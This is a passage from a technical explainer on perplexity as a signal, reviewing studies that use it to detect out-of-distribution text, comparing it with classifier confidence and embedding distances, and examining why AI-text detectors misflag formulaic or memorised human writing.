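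Step 1 is also hard in practice because it needs the training data, which many developers don't publish. Averaging over samples from the model avoids this, but the result depends on the prompt and the decoding method, as the drop from 3.5 to 1.5 bits in GPT-2's texts shows. A developer who knows what normal input looks like, such as past customer questions, can instead measure the average on that input alone. This gives a clearer reference value, but the detector then works only for that kind of text.

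Nalisnick and colleagues tried their test only on image models, and no one seems to have published a trial of it on text. The closest evidence comes from ordinary perplexity. *AP-OOD* (2026) used Pythia-160M, a small model trained on the Pile, to score text from several other sources. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.99 for Twitter posts, 0.65 for posts from the forum 4chan and 0.48 for a collection of reports.

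A two-sided test probably would not help much with the reports. Their AUROC was near 0.5, which suggests that their perplexities largely overlapped with those of normal text. If the reports had consistently been too predictable, like the house numbers, the AUROC would have been close to zero, and checking for unusually low perplexity would have caught them. A two-sided test could still work if the reports were concentrated at both extremes, but the AUROC alone is not enough to tell whether they were.

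## Detecting text that differs from the training data

Out-of-distribution text may involve a semantic shift or a background shift. A semantic shift is a change in the content that decides the label. For example, a program that books flights may receive a request for meal vouchers, which calls for an answer it never learned to give. A background shift occurs when a classifier of film reviews receives a restaurant review. The subject and vocabulary are new, but words such as "best" still show whether the review is positive.

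Perplexity detected background shift much better than semantic shift in the experiments in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. Arora and colleagues compared it with a classifier's confidence, the highest probability the classifier gives to any label. They treated both high perplexity and low confidence as signs of out-of-distribution input.

### Why the two scores detect different changes

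The comparison rests on a simplified model in which every text has content features that depend on the label and background features that do not. By Bayes' rule,

P(label | text) ∝ P(content | label) × P(label)

The probability of the background is the same for every label, so it cancels out. An ideal classifier would be equally confident about a film review and a restaurant review with the same content. The log-likelihood of a text includes both parts:

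log P(text) = log P(content) + log P

Perplexity can therefore respond to a change in either content or background, but ordinary variation in background may hide a small change in content. Suppose normal texts of 100 tokens have an average log-perplexity of 3 nats with a standard deviation of 0.5. If a new subject raises the negative log-likelihood of five tokens in each text by 2 nats per token, the average rises by only 0.1 nats. With bell-shaped distributions, the AUROC is 0.56, barely better than guessing. If a new style instead raises the negative log-likelihood of every token by 1 nat, the AUROC is 0.92.

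To test this on real texts, Arora and colleagues trained RoBERTa (110 million parameters) to classify the normal data in each experiment and GPT-2 (117 million) to predict it. For semantic shift, they withheld some classes of news items and Wikipedia entries from training. For background shift, they paired datasets that share a task but differ in source. SST-2 and IMDB contain film reviews, and Yelp contains reviews of businesses. In SNLI, MNLI and RTE, the task is to decide whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis.

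The table gives the AUROC of both scores. The last column shows how many percentage points the classifier's accuracy rose or fell on the OOD data.

| Normal data | OOD data | Perplexity | Classifier confidence | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 5 classes | News, 36 other classes | 0.602 | 0.789 | – |
| Wikipedia, 4 classes | Wikipedia, 10 other classes | 0.754 | 0.888 | – |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 0.979 | 0.662 | −1.8 |
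| SST-2 | Yelp | 0.987 | 0.575 | +0.6 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 0.969 | 0.826 | −6.3 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 0.779 | 0.671 | −0.1 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 0.989 | 0.859 | −9.3 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 0.866 | 0.618 | −5.0 |
| SNLI | RTE | 0.946 | 0.787 | −22.6 |
| SNLI | MNLI | 0.967 | 0.756 | −12.2 |
| RTE | SNLI | 0.812 | 0.451 | +6.9 |
| RTE | MNLI | 0.814 | 0.555 | +2.2 |
| MNLI | SNLI | 0.757 | 0.561 | −4.4 |
| MNLI | RTE | 0.680 | 0.765 | −8.3 |

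Perplexity was the weaker detector on both semantic shifts and the stronger one on eleven of the twelve background shifts. On news, a cut-off that caught 95% of the texts from unseen classes would also flag 88.5% of those from familiar classes, which is too many to be useful. The false-positive rate can be high even when the AUROC looks respectable. With IMDB film reviews as the normal data, catching 95% of the Yelp reviews would mean flagging 70.2% of the film reviews.

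Arora and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on word counts from both normal and OOD data, although a real detector would not have the OOD data. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.720 on news, so the news classes probably share much of their vocabulary. On the Wikipedia entries it reached 0.996, compared with 0.754 for perplexity. The words in those entries were almost enough to identify the new classes, but perplexity lost much of that information by averaging over all tokens.

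Perplexity seems to have depended more on the form of the reviews than on their subject. SST-2 and IMDB are both about films, yet perplexity separated them better than it separated IMDB's film reviews from Yelp's business reviews. SST-2 entries are one or two sentences long, while IMDB reviews are a full paragraph. Length alone cannot explain the result, because longer texts tend to have lower perplexity, which should have made IMDB reviews score as normal under the model trained on SST-2. Length did determine the result when the researchers used raw log-likelihood. Under a model trained on IMDB, nearly all SST-2 entries scored as more normal than IMDB reviews, giving an AUROC near zero.

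A detectable shift also does not always make a classifier less accurate. The model trained on SST-2 flagged Yelp reviews almost perfectly, but the classifier was slightly more accurate on those reviews than on SST-2 data. Rejecting every flagged review would therefore have discarded correct predictions. Detection was more useful for SNLI and RTE, where accuracy fell by 22.6 points. Across the twelve background shifts, the correlation between the AUROC of perplexity and the loss of accuracy was about 0.3. Arora and colleagues suggest that when a classifier remains accurate under a background shift, adapting it to the new domain may be better than rejecting the input.

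### Test sets that reverse the ranking

Researchers also build test sets that exploit known weaknesses of classifiers. Arora and colleagues tried eight of these. They used IMDB as the normal data for the set of edited film reviews and MNLI for the other seven.

| Test set | How the texts were made | Perplexity | Classifier confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | Templates in which premise and hypothesis share most words | 0.983 | 0.550 |
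| Edited IMDB reviews | Minimal edits by people to reverse the opinion | 0.535 | 0.637 |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | 0.445 | 0.605 |
| Spelling Errors | One word of the premise misspelled | 0.439 | 0.577 |
| Word Overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | 0.424 | 0.617 |
| Numerical Reasoning | Statements about quantities with much shared wording | 0.275 | 0.758 |
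| Length Mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the premise | 0.196 | 0.516 |
| Antonym | Premise repeated with a word changed to its opposite | 0.045 | 0.553 |

On the last three sets, perplexity did far worse than guessing because repetition made the abnormal texts easier to predict than the normal ones. Word Overlap adds a four-word phrase once, and perplexity had an AUROC of 0.424. Length Mismatch adds the same phrase five times, and the AUROC fell to 0.196.

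The reversal on Antonym was more extreme because almost the whole hypothesis is copied from the premise. Suppose a normal example has a 20-token premise with an average loss of 3.5 nats per token and a new 10-token hypothesis with an average loss of 2.5, for a perplexity of 23.7. In an Antonym example, the hypothesis repeats the 20-token premise with one word changed. If the 19 copied tokens each have a loss of 0.5 nats and the changed word has a loss of 8, the perplexity of the pair is 8.9. The changed word determines the label and is hard to predict, but the copied words lower the average loss far more than the changed word raises it.

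Numbers are also often hard to predict, which may be why the reversal on Numerical Reasoning was milder. The shared wording still lowered the average enough that most of these examples looked more normal than real ones.

HANS also has a large overlap between premise and hypothesis, yet perplexity detected it almost perfectly. Arora and colleagues attribute this to the unusual sentence structures that the templates produce. Overlap thus reverses the ranking only when it lowers perplexity more than the rest of the text raises it. Flagging low perplexity instead of high would raise the AUROC on Antonym to 0.955 but lower it on HANS to 0.017.

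The scores for Negation, Word Overlap and the edited reviews were closer to 0.5, as expected when a few words change in a longer text. The score below 0.5 for Spelling Errors is harder to explain, because a misspelling should raise perplexity. It suggests that these examples also differed from the comparison data in some other way.

Classifier confidence did little better on most of the sets. The sets test shortcuts that classifiers wrongly rely on, such as treating shared words as a sign of implication, so a classifier can be wrong with high confidence. The word-count classifier scored at least 0.973 on all seven sets made by rules. Someone who knew what to look for could have caught these texts easily, but a detector of unknown abnormalities can't be built with that knowledge.

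### Scoring the model's own output

A detector can score the output of a summarisation or translation model as well as its input. The output's perplexity is calculated as usual, except that each token's probability also depends on the input. It measures the model's confidence in its output, not how unusual the input is. Detectors use it in the hope that confidence will be lower when the input is unfamiliar.

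Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested output perplexity as a way to detect unfamiliar text, using a summariser trained on BBC news. It detected Reddit stories fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.909, but scored only 0.424 on articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. The model's summaries of these articles tended to have lower perplexity than its summaries of BBC articles.

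One reason may be that the summariser, when given a CNN article, often wrote "All images are copyrighted" as the summary. A stock sentence is easy to predict whatever the article is about, so a model that falls back on one can have low perplexity because it has failed to summarise the text.

Output perplexity was also a poor detector for a model trained to translate English news into French, with an AUROC of 0.343 for texts about information technology, 0.359 for subtitles and 0.363 for medical texts. Three measures of output quality, two for translations and one for summaries, were mostly weak detectors too.

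### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren and colleagues propose comparing texts by their embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text inside the model, and texts that the model processes in similar ways tend to have similar embeddings. Their score, the relative Mahalanobis distance, takes five steps:

1. Run the model on many normal texts. For each text, average the final-layer vectors of all its tokens to get a single embedding z.
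2. Compute the mean μ of these embeddings and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how far they spread in each direction and how the directions vary together.
3. Measure the distance of a new text from the normal ones as MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 with a broad background collection in place of the normal texts, which gives a second distance, MD₀(z).
5. Subtract the second distance from the first. A positive result means that the text fits the background better than the normal data, and a high one is a sign of OOD input.

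The matrix in step 3 adjusts for directions in which normal texts differ a lot. If their embeddings have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a deviation of 2 units from the mean adds 1 to the distance in the first direction and 16 in the second.

The subtraction in step 5 corrects for texts that are far from everything. Suppose one text has a distance of 900 from the BBC articles and 950 from general web pages, while another has distances of 850 and 700. Plain Mahalanobis distance ranks the first as more abnormal, but the relative distances are −50 and 150, so the second is more suspicious. Dividing a text's probability by its probability under a second model follows the same reasoning.

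The method works on either the input or the output. For outputs, Ren and colleagues fitted the distribution for normal text to human-written summaries and translations, and the background distribution to the model's own outputs for general web text. They expected those outputs to contain more of the faults that unfamiliar input causes, which would increase the contrast with the human-written text.

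In 2026, *AP-OOD* repeated many of these experiments with newly trained detectors and a new translation model. The table compares the AUROC of output perplexity in both studies with the AUROC of relative Mahalanobis distance on outputs in the first study.

| Text given to the model | Relative distance, Ren and colleagues | Perplexity, Ren and colleagues | Perplexity, *AP-OOD* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Summarising* | | | |
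| CNN and *Daily Mail* articles | 0.958 | 0.424 | 0.417 |
| Articles from 38 publications | 0.962 | 0.665 | 0.529 |
| Reddit stories | 0.998 | 0.909 | 0.826 |
| Casual dialogues | 0.998 | 0.851 | 0.779 |
| *Translating* | | | |
| Information technology | 0.951 | 0.343 | 0.913 |
| Subtitles | 0.959 | 0.359 | 0.913 |
| Medical texts | 0.845 | 0.363 | 0.731 |
| The Koran | 0.939 | 0.657 | 0.718 |
| Legal texts | 0.355 | 0.392 | 0.451 |

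Both studies found that perplexity fails on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, but their results for translation differ. In the later study, perplexity beat most of the methods based on output embeddings when tested on translation. *AP-OOD* gives a reason why perplexity should work better for translation than for summarising. A sentence has few correct translations, so uncertainty suggests that the input is unfamiliar, whereas an article has many good summaries, and a model may be uncertain which to write even when the article is familiar. This cannot explain the results of the first study, in which perplexity did worse on translation than on summarising.

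The two translation models had the same basic design and training data. Ren and colleagues trained theirs for 2 million steps, compared with 100,000 in *AP-OOD*, and the software settings also differed. Any of these differences might matter, but neither study tested whether they do. It is therefore still unclear whether output perplexity can detect unfamiliar texts in translation, and a developer would have to check this on the particular model.

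The plain embedding distance was also unstable. On outputs for CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, its AUROC was 0.944 in the first study and 0.627 in the second. The relative version was much more stable, at 0.958 and 0.934, but it also needs a background collection.

### The legal text that every method missed

None of the scores that Ren and colleagues tried could distinguish legal texts from normal data. The best had an AUROC of 0.511. Relative distance did worse than guessing, because it tended to place legal sentences closer to the training data than ordinary test sentences.

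The researchers then measured how much of each test set's wording also appeared in the training data. The legal texts had the highest overlap in single words, at 48.8%, and the second-highest overall. The researchers suggest that this similarity contributed to the low scores. The legal texts were also hard to detect in *AP-OOD*, where the best method reached only 0.650 on the same collection.

Accepting the legal texts may be less of a failure than it seems. The benchmark counts them as OOD because they come from a different collection, but their language may still be similar to the training data. If the model translates them well, the detector is right to accept them. Poor translations would mean that the problem lies in something that can't be detected from the wording or the average embedding.

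### What an average embedding can miss

Averaging can hide abnormal text when using embeddings as well as perplexity. *AP-OOD* gives an example with two-token texts, where each token is represented by two numbers. Normal texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while abnormal texts have tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text average close to (0, 0), so a distance between averages cannot separate them, even though no abnormal token resembles a normal one.

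The proposed remedy replaces the plain average with several weighted averages. The detector learns a set of directions from normal data. For each direction w, it gives a token with embedding z a weight proportional to exp(β × wᵀz), which favours tokens that point in that direction. It then compares the weighted average for the new text with that of the whole training set, and adds up the squared differences. If β is zero, all tokens count equally, and the method can reduce to the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

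On the inputs to the BBC summariser, this raised the AUROC for CNN and *Daily Mail* articles from 0.690 with the plain distance to 0.975, without training on any examples of abnormal text. The learned weights were hard to interpret. When the researchers inspected some of the flagged outputs, they could seldom trace the abnormality to particular tokens.

### Embeddings without further training

A developer may not need to train the model on the normal data. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, used pretrained RoBERTa without fine-tuning it, and used the normal texts only to estimate the means and covariance. With posts from internet newsgroups as the normal data, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of at least 0.990 on all seven OOD datasets, and six of the seven rounded to 1.000. With IMDB as the normal data, its AUROC on SST-2 was 0.996. Fine-tuning RoBERTa as a classifier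 reduced this to 0.893.

However, when the researchers divided one collection of news items into familiar and unseen classes, training the released model on the familiar classes raised its score from 0.550 to 0.877. A second measure, based on the distance to the nearest normal texts, rose from 0.816 to 0.925.

Plots of the embeddings suggest an explanation. In the released model, texts from one domain form a single cluster, far from other domains, with its classes mixed together. Training a classifier separates the classes, which leaves gaps where texts from unseen classes can stand out. It also moves texts from other domains closer to the training classes, so a change of domain becomes harder to detect.

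The near-perfect results come from easy comparisons. Most of the OOD datasets belong to entirely different tasks. For example, newsgroup posts are compared with sentence pairs used to judge whether one sentence implies the other. Arora and colleagues left such cases out because people usually know what task a system is for and rarely give it text meant for another. Uppaal and colleagues did not compare their method with perplexity, so their results do not show how much an embedding would improve on perplexity for these datasets.

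### Evidence that perplexity tracks the training data

Perplexity did better than plain Mahalanobis distance in one direct comparison. *AP-OOD* used both to score texts with Pythia-160M, treating the Pile as the normal data. The scores apply to the input because the model writes no summary or translation. The table extends the earlier results for Twitter, 4chan and company reports.

| OOD text | Perplexity | Plain Mahalanobis distance | *AP-OOD*'s method |
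|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter posts | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.991 |
| Articles on long COVID | 0.895 | 0.755 | 0.918 |
| Clinical records | 0.859 | 0.757 | 0.864 |
| 4chan posts | 0.651 | 0.353 | 0.880 |
| Annual company reports | 0.483 | 0.547 | 0.681 |
| Average | 0.776 | 0.678 | 0.867 |

On three of the five collections, perplexity came within 0.03 of the specialised method or slightly beat it, and it needs no additional training. But its average of 0.776 is a poor guide to any single case. With a cut-off that accepts 95% of normal text, about 3% of the Twitter posts would pass as normal, compared with 87% of the company reports.

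These results do not show whether text with high perplexity is actually unlike the training data. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) checked this for OLMo, which was possible because its training data, Dolma, is public. They altered a set of simple true and false statements by adding typing errors or stray punctuation, negating the statements, translating them, or reordering their words to match the speech of the film character Yoda. They then counted how often the six-token sequences in each version of the set occurred in Dolma.

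Versions of the statements with sequences that were more common in the training data had lower average perplexity under OLMo, with a correlation of −0.69. This supports perplexity as a measure of unfamiliarity, because the sequence counts come from the training data and not from the model. But the correlation is based on only twelve averages, so a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −0.2 to −0.9, and the relationship may be much weaker for individual texts. None of the alterations made the statements repetitive, and the relationship would be most likely to fail for repetitive text.

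Haller and colleagues also trained small classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's internal activity. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the classifiers had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original statements, but this fell as typing errors and other changes raised perplexity. The researchers found the same decline for OLMo when they used the Dolma counts in place of perplexity. The decline varied in strength, and there was no clear decline for two Gemma 3 models on a set of exam questions.

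Negating true statements made them false but did not change average perplexity. Perplexity can therefore accurately measure how familiar the wording is and still fail to detect a change that reverses the text's meaning.

### When perplexity succeeds

The breadth of the normal data affects detection even when the OOD text stays the same. In experiments by Arora and colleagues, GPT-2 detected RTE with an AUROC of 0.946 after training on SNLI, but only 0.680 after training on MNLI, which draws on ten genres. A model trained on many kinds of writing tends to assign higher likelihood to a new kind, which makes the new text harder to detect.

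The same asymmetry appeared when the researchers trained separate models on five of MNLI's genres. Perplexity beat classifier confidence in all 20 combinations of training and test genres, but a model trained on fiction detected articles from the magazine *Slate* with an AUROC of 0.816, while a model trained on *Slate* detected fiction with an AUROC of 0.606. *Slate*'s articles may be more varied. Telephone conversations were the easiest to detect whichever other genre the model was trained on, with AUROCs between 0.830 and 0.927, probably because transcribed speech differs from edited prose in almost every sentence.

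The amount of changed text also affects detection. Arora and colleagues attached unrelated passages to SST-2 reviews, using Wikipedia text for the normal examples and online comments for the out-of-distribution (OOD) ones. As the passages grew from 25 to 200 words, perplexity separated the two groups better, while separation by classifier confidence changed much less. In a similar test with news, moving more classes from the normal data to the OOD data mainly improved detection by classifier confidence.

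Perplexity thus works best when normal text comes from a narrow source, the scoring model was trained on that source, and abnormal text differs in style enough that most of it is harder to predict. A help desk that handles only short questions about one product might meet these conditions if the unwanted input consists of contracts or computer code, but not if it consists of equally ordinary questions about another product. For those questions, classifier confidence or embeddings from a model trained on the known classes would be a better choice. Repetitive input needs a separate check in either case.

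Output perplexity can still help to choose among answers. Ren and colleagues found that it predicted the quality of summaries and translations reasonably well when the input resembled the training data. When the input differed from the training data, combining perplexity with an embedding score worked much better than perplexity alone.

These conditions are hardest to establish for a general-purpose chatbot. Its training data is often unpublished and can cover so much of the web that few texts are clearly outside it. Several later stages of training also change what counts as normal for the model. *AP-OOD* lists these as open problems for large language models.

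## Formulaic and well-known writing mistaken for machine writing

A perplexity-based AI-text detector labels a text machine-written if its perplexity under a scoring model falls below a cut-off. Perplexity can be low because a language model wrote the text, because it appeared many times in the scoring model's training data, or because a person wrote it in the stock phrases of a genre, and the score does not show which.

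Some detectors also measure burstiness. Ars Technica's *Why AI detectors think the US Constitution was written by AI* (2023) describes it as variation in sentence length and structure, while Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes it as variation in how surprising the words are. The two descriptions overlap, because a short sentence tends to have a higher perplexity than a long one when each is scored separately. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) calculate burstiness as the standard deviation of the sentences' perplexities divided by their mean. Four sentences with perplexities of 20, 25, 60 and 95 have a burstiness of 0.60. Four with perplexities of 18, 20, 20 and 22 have a burstiness of 0.07, which a detector would treat as a sign of machine writing.

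### Why generated text tends to score low

Part of the reason is how developers set up text generation. A temperature below 1 makes probable tokens more probable, and nucleus sampling removes the least probable ones. Baidya and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and nucleus sampling at 0.9 when they had the open model Mistral-7B answer questions from Reddit.

Suppose a model gives three next tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With these settings, it would choose the first 73% of the time, the second 27% of the time and the third never. If every step were like this one, text by a writer whose choices matched the original probabilities would have a perplexity of 2.5, compared with 2.0 for the model's text.

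Without such settings, generated text can be harder to predict than human text, as Holtzman and colleagues found with pure sampling from GPT-2 Large. Baidya and colleagues believe that newer models score low because their training pushes them towards fluent, probable wording. They also suggest that the generators and scoring models learned from some of the same data, so the generators tend to produce wording that the scoring models predict easily. Both explanations are plausible, but Baidya and colleagues did not test them.

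### How much overlap remains

The benchmark in *Detecting the Machine* uses two collections of answers to questions. HC3 pairs human answers with answers by an early version of ChatGPT, and covers Reddit, finance, medicine and other fields. ELI5 pairs human answers from Reddit with answers by Mistral-7B. The researchers matched the lengths of human and machine answers to within 20%, then scored the answers with five models. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest versions of GPT-2.

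| Scoring model | Collection | Median perplexity, human | Median perplexity, machine | AUROC | Accuracy at best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | HC3 | 44.3 | 11.4 | 0.910 | 88.1% |
| GPT-2 Small | ELI5 | 40.4 | 18.0 | 0.907 | 83.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | HC3 | 26.4 | 6.4 | 0.892 | 86.1% |
| GPT-2 XL | ELI5 | 25.1 | 10.0 | 0.931 | 86.6% |

Across the five scoring models, the median perplexity of machine answers was 0.24 to 0.45 times that of human answers, and the AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.93. An AUROC of 0.91 means that in about 9% of random pairs of one human and one machine answer, the human answer had the lower perplexity. Even the cut-off that worked best on these texts classified only 82% to 89% of them correctly. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, since half of the texts were human.

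A school could choose a stricter cut-off to protect honest writers, but it would miss most machine-written text. If the scores of human and machine texts followed bell curves with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.91 would catch only about a third of machine texts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

A wider gap between the human and machine medians did not improve detection. The machine median was about a quarter of the human median on HC3 and more than two fifths of it on ELI5, yet the AUROCs were similar. HC3 covers several genres, and differences between them may have increased the overlap between human and machine text.

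This was probably an easy test. About 70% of the human answers in HC3 and all of those in ELI5 came from Reddit, where people write informally, so the benchmark contains little of the formal prose most likely to look machine-written. The generators are also old. In *Voice Under Revision*, rewrites by the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro had only slightly lower perplexity than the human originals, although a rewrite keeps more human wording than a new answer does.

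### Texts the scoring model has memorised

In 2023, people shared screenshots of AI-text detectors classifying the US Constitution as machine-written. Ars Technica reports that GPTZero rated a section of it as likely to be entirely AI-written, and that another detector, ZeroGPT, also classified it as AI-written. OpenAI's classifier rated it as unclear. Passages from the Bible produced similar results.

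Edward Tian, who created GPTZero, told Ars Technica that the Constitution is "fed repeatedly into the training data of many large language models". He said that many models therefore learn to generate similar text, and that GPTZero flags text a model is likely to generate. This explanation fits the way perplexity works, because a model that has seen a passage many times can predict each word from the ones before it, which gives the passage low perplexity.

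The case doesn't prove that memorisation was the cause, because the Constitution's formal legal prose could also explain the result. Testing an unpublished legal text in the same style would help separate the two explanations, since the scoring model could not have memorised it. Ars Technica reports only individual examples, which don't establish an error rate.

Many student essays quote famous texts, which can lower an essay's perplexity enough to make it look machine-written. Suppose a 500-token essay would normally have a perplexity of 44, the median for human text in HC3 under GPT-2 Small. If 150 of its tokens are instead a memorised quotation with an average loss of 0.2 nats per token, the perplexity falls to 15, not far above ChatGPT's median of 11. Removing quotations before scoring would avoid this.

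### Low perplexity does not prove memorisation

Unlike the Constitution, some highly predictable passages do not come from the training data. Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, tested whether highly predictable passages written by a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters came from its training data. They could check because that data, the Pile, is public.

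The researchers took short extracts from Wikipedia articles on cryptography, drugs, genetics and nuclear physics, and had the model continue them. They then looked for stretches in which the model gave every token a probability of at least 0.9, divided these into overlapping windows of six tokens, and searched the Pile for exact matches.

| Topic | Low-perplexity windows | Found in the Pile | Found more than 50 times |
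|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 988 | 67% | 50% |
| Cryptography | 1,336 | 38% | 14% |
| Genetics | 1,337 | 36% | 17% |
| Nuclear physics | 1,040 | 25% | 8% |

Only 41% of the 4,701 windows had a match. The true share could be higher, because the search index split words into tokens differently from Pythia and may have missed some matches. But some prompts came from the Pile, and 21% of the windows repeated part of the prompt, which would raise the number of matches.

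Even a match is weak evidence of memorisation, because a window that occurs hundreds of times is usually standard wording. Wuhrmann and colleagues name legal disclaimers, licence terms and web-page code as typical examples. A window that occurs in fewer than five places may be a copied passage.

Many of the windows without a match were predictable only in context. When the researchers scored them without the preceding text, their perplexities varied widely and some were high. After a paragraph about encryption, for example, a sentence about using a key to decrypt information is easy to predict even if nobody has written it before. The study analysed only machine-written text, but the same can happen when a person writes about a narrow subject. Searching the web for matching text would therefore not clear everyone who is wrongly suspected because their writing has low perplexity.

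### Conventional genres

Conventional writing is new text made largely of familiar phrases and structures. A literature review introduces one study after another, a contract repeats standard clauses, and a student's template answer follows prescribed wording. If such conventions reduce the average loss by 1 nat per token, a text's perplexity falls from 44 to about 16.

Evidence on how often formulaic writing causes false positives is uneven. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Dalalah and Dalalah in which literature reviews were especially prone to false positives, presumably because their formulaic style resembles language model output. It also cites Rashidi and colleagues, who found false-positive rates of up to about 8% for human-written medical manuscripts, depending on the type of journal. Ars Technica mentions legal writing as another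 genre with low perplexity but gives no rate, and there seem to be no published rates for legal clauses or template answers.

People also mistake human writing for machine writing. In *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts with detectors and blinded human reviewers*, blinded reviewers judged 14% of genuine abstracts to be generated and 32% of generated abstracts to be genuine.

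*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) reports a much higher rate of false positives. The researchers ran 13 detectors with default settings on academic manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT was in wide use. A detector based on log-likelihood wrongly flagged 99.8% of the manuscripts as machine-written. The writers were not native English speakers, but the rate was 99.9% after native speakers edited the manuscripts, so unpolished English cannot explain the false positives.

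This result reflects the cut-off more than academic prose, since a cut-off that flags almost every manuscript is clearly too high for the genre. A lower one would flag fewer, but testing on these manuscripts cannot establish whether it would still catch machine-written papers, because they were all written by humans. Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two models, flagged 0.0% of the same manuscripts.

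Commercial detectors can do much better on formal writing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts from four fields.

| Field | 2013–15, either detector | 2023–25, Pangram | 2023–25, GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Computer science | 0% | 9.6% | 6.0% |
| Political science | 0% | 24.1% | 15.2% |
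| Theology | 0% | 26.6% | 15.2% |

The recent abstracts may not be false positives, since their authors could have used AI. If the conventions of theology or political science alone triggered these detectors, some of the older abstracts should have been flagged too. Undisclosed AI use likely explains much of the difference, though academic style may also have changed.

Karr and colleagues found that abstracts with more long words and more standard academic vocabulary tended to get higher AI scores, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.35. They calculated these correlations on the original abstracts and AI rewrites together, so they do not show that such words cause false positives in human writing.

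### How current commercial detectors perform

Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words each, written before 2022 by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the machine texts. Each model wrote some passages from a simple prompt and others in imitation of an author, after reading five of that author's passages. The table shows the share of each kind of text that the detectors misclassified.

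| Text | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, blogs | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Human, fiction | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Human, scientific | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| AI, simple prompt | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| AI, imitating a blogger | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| AI, imitating a fiction writer | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| AI, imitating a scientist | 25% | 24% | 29% |

Pangram and GPTZero never labeled human writing as machine-written, and all three detectors caught nearly every text generated from a simple prompt. Pangram missed 10% of the imitations, GPTZero missed 11% and the third detector missed 18%. Scientific writing was the hardest genre for all three. Pangram missed 48% of Gemini's scientific imitations, though there were only 33 of these passages.

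The human passages had been public for years, so some were probably in the training data of language models, yet GPTZero flagged none of them. Being in the training data is therefore not enough to make GPTZero flag a passage, but few of these passages can have been copied as often as the Constitution.

With zero errors in 495 passages, the actual false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or somewhat higher because each author contributed five passages. Small rates matter when schools check many essays. Northern Illinois University, which cites an earlier Bloomberg test with false-positive rates of 1–2%, gives the example of 2.235 million first-year students who each write ten essays. If the students wrote all the essays themselves, a rate of 1% would lead to about 224,000 false accusations, and a rate of 0.6% would lead to about 134,000.

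The false-positive rate also depends on which verdicts a school treats as an accusation. Both Pangram and GPTZero can label a text "mixed", meaning partly human and partly AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false-positive rates for the "AI" label on essays submitted before ChatGPT. Counting "mixed" labels and low-confidence verdicts as well raised GPTZero's rate about tenfold.

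When Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of human-written abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the results and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%, depending on the period. Whether these flags are errors depends on what help the rules allow. Both detectors flagged 4% or fewer of the AI versions after a commercial tool designed to evade detection had rewritten them.

### Classifiers that do not rely on perplexity

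Pangram doesn't use perplexity, so its results don't show how well perplexity works. According to Epoch AI, Pangram is a neural network trained to tell human from AI writing, and its developers reduce false positives by "hard-negative mining", finding human texts that the classifier gets wrong and training it on them. GPTZero uses perplexity and burstiness, but Ars Technica reported in 2023 that it combined them with a trained neural network. GPTZero's low error rate therefore doesn't show that a simple perplexity cut-off would do as well.

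Trained classifiers also mistake human writing for machine writing, and low perplexity may not explain these errors. Of the 19 human passages that Originality.ai wrongly flagged, 16 were fiction and only one was scientific. If formulaic prose were the cause, there would probably be more errors on scientific writing. Epoch AI describes Originality.ai as a classifier trained on labelled human and AI writing, so gaps in its training data may have caused the errors, but the test cannot confirm this.

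*Detecting the Machine* reports that a classifier based on DeBERTa, a model for analysing text, had an AUROC of 0.991 on HC3, the collection it was trained on, but was only 57% accurate on ELI5. It recognised nearly all the machine answers in ELI5, so it must have wrongly flagged about 85% of the human ones. A simple perplexity cut-off with GPT-2 Small was 84% accurate on ELI5, so most of the human answers that the classifier flagged cannot have looked machine-written by perplexity.

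Baidya and colleagues think the classifier had adapted too closely to the formal style of HC3. That is probably only part of the explanation, since most of HC3's human answers came from the same Reddit forum as ELI5's. The AUROC on ELI5 was still 0.876, so the classifier ranked most pairs of human and machine answers correctly, and a higher cut-off would have prevented many of the false positives.

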